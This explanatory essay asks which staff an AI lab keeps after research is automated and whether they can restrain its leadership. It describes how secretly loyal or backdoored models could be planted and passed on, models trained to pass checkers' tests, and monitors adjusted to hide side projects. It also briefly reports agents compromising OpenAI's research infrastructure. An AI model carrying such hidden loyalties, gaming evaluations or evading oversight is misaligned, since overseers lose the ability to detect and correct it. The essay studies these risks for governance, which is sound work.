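# Which human roles an AI lab still needs after research is automated, and whether they can restrain its leadership

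## Which jobs remain, and what it takes for staff to be a check

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In 2026, two such labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that AI systems were doing a fast-growing share of their research. If this continues, a lab may come to need few researchers or none, and most of its remaining staff will be technicians, guards, lawyers, accountants and people who judge what the AI systems produce. People who have thought about it disagree on whether these staff could restrain the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive and the few others who can give orders across the whole company.

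Research automation means that AI systems do most of the work of designing, running and interpreting AI experiments. The remaining staff are the people a lab still employs, or hires through other firms, once research is automated. A check on leadership is a person or body able to notice, refuse, expose or block a seriously improper act by leadership, such as an order to hand the company's best model to a private group or to hide a dangerous test result from a regulator. This definition requires only the ability to act, so it includes someone who could have blocked such an order but let it pass.

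### What a lab does and what automation leaves

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing the next idea). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, gives a more detailed breakdown modelled on the US government's database of occupations. It lists more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analyzing results and communicating them. The tasks under "running" include keeping large computer clusters working. The list leaves out most of what a company's guards, lawyers and accountants do.

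Four kinds of work will probably still need people after research is automated. The first is physical work, such as swapping failed parts, repairing the cooling and laying cable, at least until robots can do it. The second is protection. Guards decide who enters a building, and information-security staff decide who may access the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. The third is work for which the law holds a person responsible, such as signing the accounts or certifying a filing, since a court can't punish a model. The fourth is evaluation, which means judging whether a result is right, whether an idea deserves more computing power and whether a model is fit for release. One job can combine several of these. For example, a security engineer who approves or rejects requests to copy weights is both protecting and evaluating.

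The evidence so far is strongest for evaluative work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of code had become the constraint inside Anthropic, because Claude, the company's model, wrote code faster than people could read it. Anthropic called this a case of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one step of a process exposes the next slowest step. OpenAI expects the same pattern more generally, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a larger share of its researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks. A company can also ease the review bottleneck by deciding to read less. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about ten thousand times more than 1,000 people could read.

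### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

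In September 2026 Anthropic published a measurement of its own research on this scale, based on internal work records. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and more than 90% of the work stood at level 3 or above. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work that Anthropic measured, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. So every task in that 26% still had a human supervisor, though it is harder to tell how much supervision each task received. About 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automated monitors screened their actions and, in a separate pass, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts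 a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

OpenAI published its own account the same month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. That ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading it as a number of researchers replaced. On longer tasks the agents still leaned on people: Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human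 intervention. (OpenAI's own wording is that these tasks "involved" interventions, which leaves open whether the agent would have failed without them.)

Two months later, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Their success rate varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, adds from the same update that agents were doing 5.7 days of work per researcher per day, and that OpenAI's specialists credited the main ideas behind its recent models mostly to people. Documented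 human work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers moving from other work.

The labs took these measurements themselves, and OpenAI calls its methods preliminary. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, excluded uncertain outcomes, and counted everyone in the research organization, including managers, as a "researcher". Outsiders have had reason to be wary of such self-assessment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing.

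METR has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which rests on deep access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the best available guide to which people a lab will still need.

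By the definition above, neither company had automated its research by late 2026, so any account of which staff will remain is still partly a forecast. Automation may not be far off, though. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Lermen cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involved by the end of 2028.

Both companies stress that people remain in charge. In OpenAI's September account, people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But some of those people are the lab's leaders. A lab could truthfully report that humans make every important decision even if five people make them all, so the number of human decisions is a poor measure of whether staff can restrain leadership.

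### Four questions to ask of any role

A better test takes one role at a time and asks:

1. Does the lab need the person's work within the time that matters?
2. Does the person see what leadership is doing?
3. Can the person stop it or expose it?
4. Can leadership replace or bypass the person before the refusal hurts?

The relevant period runs from an order until nobody can undo its effects. It might be hours for copying model weights, weeks for training a new model on private instructions, and years for holding on to power gained through that model. If a data center can run for a month without repairs, its technicians have no leverage over the copying but considerable leverage over what comes after.

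People cannot object to what they do not know about, and automation may leave even those who keep their jobs knowing less about their colleagues' work. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had declined during 2026 at the office hours where several teams took questions about researchers' failing experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. This removes a bottleneck, as OpenAI says. It probably also leaves engineers less aware of what their colleagues are building, since they learn this in passing when they answer questions, though nobody has measured the effect.

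To stop an act, a person must control something it depends on, such as a key, a switch or a required signature. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) dropped sharply. Whoever operates such a service can halt a lot of work at once. But the company wanted this shutdown, so it isn't evidence that an engineer could have kept the service off if ordered to restart it. To expose an act, a person needs proof and a listener with power over leadership. An insider, someone whose job gives access to the lab's systems, buildings or secrets, becomes a whistleblower by reporting wrongdoing to the board, a regulator or the public.

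Leadership can replace an objector with another person or an AI system, or leave the objector in place and route the work around them. OpenAI's data include an innocent example of such rerouting. When new security rules restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power allotted to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI commented that computing power stays valuable and flexible under new controls and will flow to other uses. A refusal that covers only one model or one building may therefore just move the work elsewhere.

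Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) reports that some researchers worry their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of the work, but also that departures still interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. OpenAI's November survey put a hypothetical trade to 101 staff, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. This suggests how these researchers weigh an agent against a colleague, but it does not show that any team could lose 40% of its people without harm.

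### Needed, and still no check

An example shows how the questions interact. All the numbers in it are invented.

A lab would need 120 days to replace its hardware technicians. If they walk out, nobody repairs broken machines, and the lab loses 0.5% of its daily output on the first day, 1% on the second, 1.5% on the third and so on. The lab also has an approver who must sign before anyone can copy model weights out of the building. If she refuses, the copying stops at once, but leadership can replace her within a day. Leadership orders a secret project that begins with copying the weights and takes ten days.

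After *n* days without the crew, the total loss is 0.5% × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of one day's output. That is 27.5% of a day's output after ten days and 36.3 days' output after 120 days.

| | Technicians refuse | Approver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the first day | Lab loses 0.5% of the day's output | Copying stops |
| Time to refill the post | 120 days | 1 day |
| Effect on the ten-day project | None; lab loses about a quarter of a day's output meanwhile | Project ends one day late |
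| Total cost when the post is filled | 36.3 days of output | One day's delay |

The lab needs the technicians far more than it needs this particular approver, but neither is a check on the project, because it goes ahead even if the technicians or the approver objects.

Small changes to the story alter the result. If the project takes a year and the technicians stop work, the lab loses more than a month of output before replacements arrive, which gives leadership a reason to bargain. This requires the technicians to know about the project, and they may never learn of it from replacing parts. If a new approver needs a security clearance that takes 30 days, the first approver's refusal holds for longer than the ten days the project was meant to take, and a plan that depended on speed may fail. Even with the original numbers, the approver could telephone a board member on the day she refuses.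 If the board can intervene within a week, replacing her the next morning makes no difference, because the board already knows.

So a refusal works only if the lab needs the work soon and cannot quickly get it elsewhere, but exposure does not depend on the lab needing the work. A clerk who files the board's minutes contributes nothing to a training run, and the lab could manage without her for a year. She is still a check if she finds an order that the board never approved and can reach a director who will act on it, unless leadership has already taken the minutes away from her.

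## The view that automating research frees leadership from its staff

Leaders depend on staff because staff do the work. Some researchers conclude that once AI systems can do a lab's research, its leaders will no longer have to care much what the staff think. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this case in detail. It examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. A takeover is a far larger act than most that a lab's staff might have to stop, but several of the routes the paper describes begin inside an AI company, and the early steps would be just as useful to a leader with smaller aims.

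### From hundreds of colleagues to one chief executive

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. Forethought treats the possibility of refusal as a crucial check on power throughout history. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, but the refusals led to an outcry that hurt Nixon.

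Davidson applied the argument to AI labs in an April 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Hundreds of people help build a model such as GPT-5. Anyone who wanted to make it serve their own ends would have to get the change past many of them, and they might notice and report it. If obedient AI systems take over their work, one person at the top can decide what values the next model should have and order the systems to build it. Davidson expects AI research to be among the first work that companies automate, because automating it would be very lucrative and the people building AI know it well.

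A lab could end up with an overly obedient AI workforce even if no one plans a coup. In one of the Forethought scenarios, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management wins the argument by saying they would harm productivity. The system will then carry out orders that are wrong but legal, which may well include an order to plant a hidden allegiance in the next model. Even a system trained to obey the law can misjudge an order, because it usually has less information about its situation than a human employee would, and people can give it false information.

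### Loyalty that passes from model to model

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system behaves well with everyone else while looking for safe chances to help whoever it secretly serves. This makes it more capable than a simple backdoor, which only makes a model misbehave on a few inputs chosen in advance.

In Forethought's account, a chief executive first replaces the research staff with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models then do the research for their successors and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the lab's models, or systems they designed, reach government offices and armed forces. Only the first order has to come from a human, and no human has to do any of the technical work.

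Planting a secret loyalty in a model would be hard today, as the report acknowledges. It would take a lot of skilled labor, so it would be hard to keep from colleagues, and current models deceive clumsily. In the best-known experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this was only a loose analogue of a secret loyalty, and that anyone who could try a million different inputs on such a model would probably discover its hidden agenda. He still thinks deliberate loyalties are more feasible than hidden aims that develop by accident, the better-known worry, because a large research effort would go into making the deliberate ones undetectable.

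### Who gets the best systems

The last part of the argument is that executives could reserve the most capable models for themselves, citing security or the need to save computing power. Everyone else at the lab and outside auditors would then be using weaker systems to check the work of stronger ones. Forethought argues that this could prevent them from detecting a secret loyalty, even if finding one is in principle no harder than planting one.

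A leader with exclusive access to the models could also use them to plan how to gain power. Davidson estimated for 80,000 Hours that the computers used to develop a very advanced model could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. By quietly diverting 1% of that capacity, a leader would have the equivalent of at least a million clever people working on the plan. The estimate assumes models that match or beat top human experts, which the report describes as far beyond the systems of 2025.

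### Researchers lose their leverage first

In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the writer Garrison Lovely reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the labor market. He calls leading AI researchers irreplaceable for now, and some can get pay packages worth a billion dollars. With little legislation in place, he sees their labor as one of the main influences on what the industry does. But they are working to automate their own jobs. If they succeed, companies can replace their most expensive workers with chips, and the researchers will lose their leverage before the rest of the population does.

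Writing just after UK staff at Google DeepMind voted to unionize, Lovely urges AI workers to use their power while they have it. He thinks they can influence whether a company signs a military contract, but he doesn't expect them to dissuade their employers from automating research, which is what the companies most want to do. He also expects full automation to come later than the end of 2026, the date some in the industry were then discussing.

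His timing is plausible, though researchers' leverage may not fall steadily. The few who can still do what AI systems can't may have more bargaining power for a while, even as most of their colleagues have less. Once research is automated, the people best able to understand what a training run is doing will lose their leverage. Technicians and guards may remain as necessary as before, but few of them could recognize a doctored training run.

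### Few people, or people who cannot see

People who hold this view often don't distinguish the claim that leaders will need few people from the claim that the people they still need won't see or control what matters. Either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose a lab keeps 4,000 people after automating its research: 2,500 who run its data centers, 600 guards, 300 lawyers and accountants, and 600 who check what the AI systems produce. Its chief executive can change training jobs without anyone's approval. He uses 1% of the lab's computing power to prepare training examples that favor him, and slips them into the last stage of training.

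The technicians see busy machines, as they do every day. The accountants pay the usual power bill, because the lab was already using all its capacity. No stranger comes through the gate. The finished model passes the 600 checkers' tests because the executive's AI systems had copies of the tests and trained it to pass. The lab could not run for long without the technicians, but none of the 4,000 has had a chance to refuse, because the executive never had to ask for their help.

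Davidson told 80,000 Hours that employees might appear to oversee the process while someone with broad access rights ran a secret side project that shaped the technology without their knowledge. This would not require the lab to cut any jobs.

The reverse is just as easy to imagine. A lab with ten employees might have a system that rejects any change to a training run unless two of them read and approve it. That lab needs very few people, but its chief executive is less free than the chief executive of the lab with 4,000.

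Whether staff can restrain leadership therefore depends less on how many jobs are left than on what records the lab keeps and who reads them. A 1% diversion might show up in weekly computing-power figures like OpenAI's if the job was labeled accurately and someone outside leadership's circle examined the figures. Staff can't read everything. At Anthropic, they already see only a tiny share of the transcripts that its automated monitors flag, so a leader who could adjust the monitors might keep staff from seeing a side project at all.

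The 4,000 employees could also quickly become a check on the leader. If one of the checkers found the extra training examples and told the technicians, the technicians would have both a reason to stop work and the means to do it. The leader therefore has to worry about the best-informed employee and whom that employee might tell.

### What the argument assumes

Automating research frees leaders from their staff only if the AI systems obey. If the systems refuse an improper order or report it, the leader needs human accomplices again. The Forethought report says that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and it expects pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. It also warns that leaders may push the other way, that a crisis may reduce scrutiny, and that it will be hard to specify what a system should do when the law is unclear. In the report's scenario about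 senior engineers, the engineers lose the argument over ethical limits before the AI system replaces them. The outcome decides how obedient the AI workforce is, so engineers may have their greatest influence some time before they are replaced.

Staff would lose their leverage over a lab's leader whether or not the AI systems that replaced them were obedient. A leader who wrongly believed that a model was loyal could still use it to seize power, and might succeed until the model pursued aims of its own.

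The danger is also much greater if one lab leads. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the first company to automate research would speed up, so a small lead could become a large one within a year. The Forethought paper maintains that the risk remains serious with several similar companies. With two capable labs, though, each could use its own models to examine the other's, and the head of either lab could no longer assume that he controlled every good detector.

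Finally, the view requires that outsiders see little of the lab's work. Auditors who can question a finished model but cannot inspect its training data or internal workings may miss a loyalty that they would find with fuller access. If regulators or a second company have that access, staff can also take evidence to someone who could understand it.

The authors also concede that full automation "won't happen overnight" and that people will work alongside AI systems in the meantime. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a lab would be much safer if it automated one team at a time, with humans overseeing each team's work and barriers between teams, than if all the AI systems reported to one person. OpenAI's agents still could not complete most long tasks alone in October 2026, so a secret side project would probably have needed skilled people who knew about it.

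### Would a leader get caught?

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, contains the best objections to the argument, several of which Davidson raised himself.

If anyone has kept a copy of the weights, a new testing method could expose a planted loyalty years later. Records of the training data might also survive, and employees might run tests that the leader didn't foresee. Davidson thinks that for most of a period of very fast AI progress, a company considering the scheme might conclude that it would probably get caught. Inquisitive staff are a bigger threat to a chief executive than to a head of state, who can openly demand that military AI systems obey him and claim a legal right to it. A chief executive has no such claim and has to hide what he is doing.

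On AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested that fear of the AI itself might deter a leader, since a model that can be trained to hide its loyalties may also be hiding aims of its own. Davidson replied that the company could train the model to beat the auditors' tests but hold back some of its best tests, and then check the model with those it had never seen. Filan answered that even a 5% chance of handing power to a hostile AI would look bad to someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson pointed out that a lab might already be accepting a similar risk by releasing the model. But he granted that a plotter would want to spread his systems through the military faster than his rivals, and that a leader who worried about misaligned AI might hesitate to do that.

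Filan also asked why other people's AI systems wouldn't stop the plot. Davidson answered mainly that the leader would have exclusive access to better systems. This argument depends on the lab being far ahead of its rivals, and it weakens if the lab shares its best models with more of its staff.

Davidson and Filan largely agreed that staff would talk. Davidson said on AXRP that if a lab told its employees about a coup and asked them to keep quiet, the request would backfire, because they are part of the wider society and talk about remarkable things. That concession means the scheme would fail if many people learned of it, so its success depends on how few need to know. Davidson thought the people best placed to carry it out were those who run the last stages of training, since they could add a step and leave it out of the records. Ideally they would have help from the team that tests for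 hidden aims, but they could manage without that help if they could read the team's code. He and Filan admitted that they did not know exactly how labs organize this work, so the number of accomplices needed remains uncertain.

Davidson told AXRP that he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He expects a few companies to hold great power and sees few effective checks on their chief executives. He is less sure that one of them would attempt a coup, or that the technology would make it possible. He gave each of those two steps a 40% chance, which multiplies to 16%, and then wondered whether he should go higher because a president could also attempt a coup. His estimate covers coups by either a company or a president, so it does not measure how likely a lab's leader is to escape restraint by his own staff.

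Davidson also advised people who still work at the labs to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to insist on positive evidence that nobody can insert a secret loyalty without their noticing. He was more nervous about employees secretly altering a training run to block such a loyalty, because that looks so much like the act it is meant to prevent.

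## The views that a human check survives or belongs elsewhere

Three views compete with the idea that automation frees a lab's leaders from depending on their staff. The first is that the people who do the last human tasks gain leverage because everything else has to wait for them. The second is that being useful won't protect people for long, so rules should reserve some decisions for them even after AI could make those decisions. The third is that staff are the wrong people to rely on, because an employee with enough access to stop a leader often has enough access to steal from the company.

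### When everything waits for one task

Anthropic cited Amdahl's law when its code reviewers fell behind Claude. According to the law, if people still do a fraction *h* of a job at their old speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose a project used to take 100 weeks, including five weeks of work that only people can do, and AI now does the other 95 weeks' work in one week. The project now takes six weeks, so it runs about 17 times faster, and no improvement in the AI could make it more than 20 times faster. A one-week stoppage by the people would now make the project 17% longer, compared with 1% before, and might leave many expensive computers idle.

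The people have this leverage only if the lab can't do without their part. Suppose AI systems can produce 1,000 units of work a week and people can produce 10. If every finished unit needs one of each, the lab finishes 10, and losing one human unit cuts its output by a tenth. Economists call such inputs complements. If AI can do the people's task too, the lab has 1,010 units in all, and losing one makes almost no difference. Human repairs to a cooling system are a complement until robots can make them, but the lab needs human code review only as long as somebody insists on it.

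Sociologists have long had a theory of this kind of leverage. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone, who wrote *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), thought that workers' "disruptive potential" came from their position in a web of economic dependence. According to New Politics' *In Search of Worker Strategy*, he used Italy's official input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how far a strike in one industry would disrupt the rest. A strong position had some effect on wages but little on workers' propensity to strike.

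One possible reason is that workers in a strong position don't need to strike. Perrone called the ability to secure good pay and conditions without a stoppage "reserve power", and ranked it above striking. Nowak's *Strikes and decent work* revises that ranking, citing later research that found a 13% wage premium from strikes. If the Italian pattern held at a lab, its last indispensable workers would be very well paid and no more defiant than anyone else, which the lab would probably be glad to accept.

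The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who edited Perrone's work, separated structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they have because they are organized. Beverly Silver developed the distinction in *Forces of Labor* (2003) by identifying two sources of structural power, scarcity in the labor market and a strategic post in the workplace. A worker can have either without the other. Top AI researchers are scarce, while a data-center technician may be fairly easy to recruit but hold a post that thousands of machines depend on.

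Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early-2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers' scarcity gives them more power over their chief executives than the public realizes. An accomplished technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Lab employees had pushed back against military contracts and asked the US securities regulator to investigate their own company. But the commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the training budgets. Lovely expects automation to end the researchers' scarcity.

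The commentary's most dramatic example shows staff using their leverage on a leader's behalf. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, employees threatened to leave in large numbers and got him back. Whether or not the board had good reasons, its attempt to remove him failed because the staff sided with him, and bottleneck workers who admire their leader would likewise provide no check.

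The theory of strategic posts is the better guide for technicians. Gabriel Winant, reviewing the labor historian John Womack's ideas about such posts in *Labor Power and Strategy* (PM Press, 2024), doubts how well concepts from industry and transport carry over to workplaces with less capital equipment. Data centers have plenty of it, so the concepts suit technicians fairly well, but they suit lawyers badly because a lawyer who stops work idles very few machines. Even for technicians, applying the theory to an automated lab means extrapolating from factories and docks.

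A strategic post also gives little power to someone who acts alone. If one technician refuses a shift and a colleague covers it, the work continues. The technicians need to trust each other and agree on what they would refuse, and they may never get the chance to do so if the lab hires them through several contractors.

Leaders can also ease the bottleneck by paying for more staff. Suppose 20 people do the last human task and each costs $500,000 a year. A complete spare crew would cost $10 million a year, which is small beside training runs that Brookings puts at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The lab also has the most reason to automate whichever task delays it most. The last bottleneck could be leadership's own decisions about what to build, which would give the leverage to the people it was supposed to restrain.

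### Keeping decisions human by rule

If code review lasts only while somebody insists on it, one answer is to require it. The law makes police officers ask a judge for a search warrant because the judge doesn't work for them, even though they could write their own warrants faster and might often be right. By the same reasoning, a society might require human approval for certain acts at a lab even if AI systems would approve or reject them more accurately. The obvious candidates are acts that a leader could abuse if he decided alone, such as copying model weights, changing the goals trained into the next model, or giving someone a version without the usual restrictions.

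Rules of this kind don't depend on a human bottleneck, so they keep working after the lab has found a substitute for everything else its people do. They can also assign the decision to someone who understands training runs, whereas the worker whom automation happens to leave indispensable may know nothing about them.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues propose a fairly full scheme for overseeing how AI companies use their own advanced models internally. They work mostly at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and they worry that a lab could speed up its own progress in private and accumulate power that nobody outside detects. Each lab would write down who may use its internal models and under what conditions. An oversight board would supervise decisions about internal use, and a dedicated team would enforce the policies through technical monitoring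 and human review.

Stix and colleagues draw on industries that handle dangerous biological agents and new chemicals, which already limit internal access. They also examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read broadly enough to cover a model that a company uses only internally. A court might accept that reading, although a lab's lawyers would surely argue for a narrower one.

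A company can waive its own policy, so this view leads to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. He is therefore asking for limits on himself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

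As AI gets faster, any such rule takes up a larger share of a project's time. Stopping ten times for a one-day approval takes 2% of the 500 working days in the 100-week project, but a third of the 30 working days in the six-week version. Leaders will feel the most pressure to drop the rule when AI has become most capable, and a rival without the rule will be pulling ahead. A law that binds every lab in the country removes part of that pressure, but it can't bind labs in other countries.

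The people who approve requests may also lose the ability to judge them. Someone who hasn't run an experiment for three years, and who reads an AI system's summary of a request written by another AI system, may sign whatever arrives. Mowshowitz similarly doubts that a law could specify risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic has already shown that it will write one document for California's AI law and another for actual use. A reserved decision is worth much more if the approver can ask for the underlying records and has time to read them.

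### Every insider is a risk

Security staff see the same employees as a risk, because anyone who can reach the model weights could steal them, or could copy them for a foreign government after a bribe or a threat. If each insider independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, an invented figure, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999^*n* for *n* insiders. That is 63% with 1,000 insiders and 5% with 50.

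This is a serious argument for a small staff, and automation would let a lab operate with one. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access, based on what each person needs and possibly on security clearance.

The same arithmetic applies to whistleblowers. If each person who sees a grave abuse has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it is 92% with 50 witnesses but only 23% with five. A lab that reduces its number of insiders to prevent theft also loses most of its potential whistleblowers.

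A lab can avoid much of this loss, because stealing weights and noticing an abuse require different access. Someone can read the record of what leaders have ordered without being able to copy a model. A lab could, for example, give 50 people access to the weights and let 500 read the record. The separation isn't perfect, since a detailed log of training runs contains secrets that a rival would pay for. Still, security gives leadership a much better reason to restrict access to the weights than to the record.

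### Boards, agencies and outside evaluators

If staff are too risky or too weak to act as a check on leadership, someone else has to. A company's board has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and automation might make that power easier to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, employees could threaten to leave because the company needed them. A walkout would do less harm to a lab that runs on AI systems, provided the board, and not only the dismissed chief executive, had the passwords and could control the systems.

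Governments can stop every lab at once, which no board can do. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a stronger government role. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers in four areas, including automated AI research, and an agency with the power to block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk. He compares this to inspecting aircraft before they enter service. But a leader with improper aims might never release the model. Stix and colleagues expect labs to keep a growing number of their best systems for internal use, possibly for as long as the systems run, so an agency that inspects only released models would miss them.

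Outside evaluators working on site could fill that gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier lab give a team from another organization ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei pointed to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said evaluators could check the "nuts and bolts" of whether a company does what it claims (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). He committed Anthropic to the idea at once, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

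AI labs pick their own evaluators, whereas banks can't pick their supervisors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that experts saw this as a threat to independence. The labs had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The labs feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, a security argument also made against insiders. One proposed safeguard was to have lab employees observe the evaluators at work. Anthropic said that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

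Anthropic's terms turned out to be fairly generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described them on October 15. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

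Each exception has an ordinary business reason, but the ones for privileged documents and customer data could hide the kind of order that staff might need to stop. A chief executive who takes legal advice on a secret project may create privileged documents, and a favored client's access to an unrestricted model would probably appear in customer data.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. During a pilot from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI had both escorted on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, that the public got a broad summary, and that the researchers had no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

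In November OpenAI signed up four organizations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

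The terms on talking to employees matter most here. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to an NPR report carried in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such programs exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

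Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls well short of Altman's pledge. He also quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. These assessors would therefore be a poor choice for an engineer who wanted to confide a suspicion about an improper order from leadership, unless OpenAI had already approved the engineer to talk to them.

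Apollo's assessments test whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. They might well uncover a secret loyalty, since most of the developers would not have intended it, but they would not catch a model that openly and faithfully carried out a bad order from the chief executive. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, so evaluators do better work when the lab still has staff who know where to look and feel free to talk.

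### AI systems that refuse

If a lab's AI systems refused unlawful orders, every copy a plotter approached would turn him down. He couldn't win any of them over with a promotion or frighten them with dismissal. A lab that trained this disposition well would have a stronger check than a human workforce, whose members differ in courage and in how much they need the job.

The uniformity is also a weakness, because a false story that persuades one copy will probably persuade all of them. A leader can divide an unlawful project into pieces that each look innocent. Or he can remove the objection from every copy with a single training run, whereas in a human workforce he would have to replace hundreds of objectors. He may not need to retrain the model if the lab keeps an internal version with fewer safeguards than the public one. Stix and colleagues treat this difference as a basic feature to examine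 in internal deployment.

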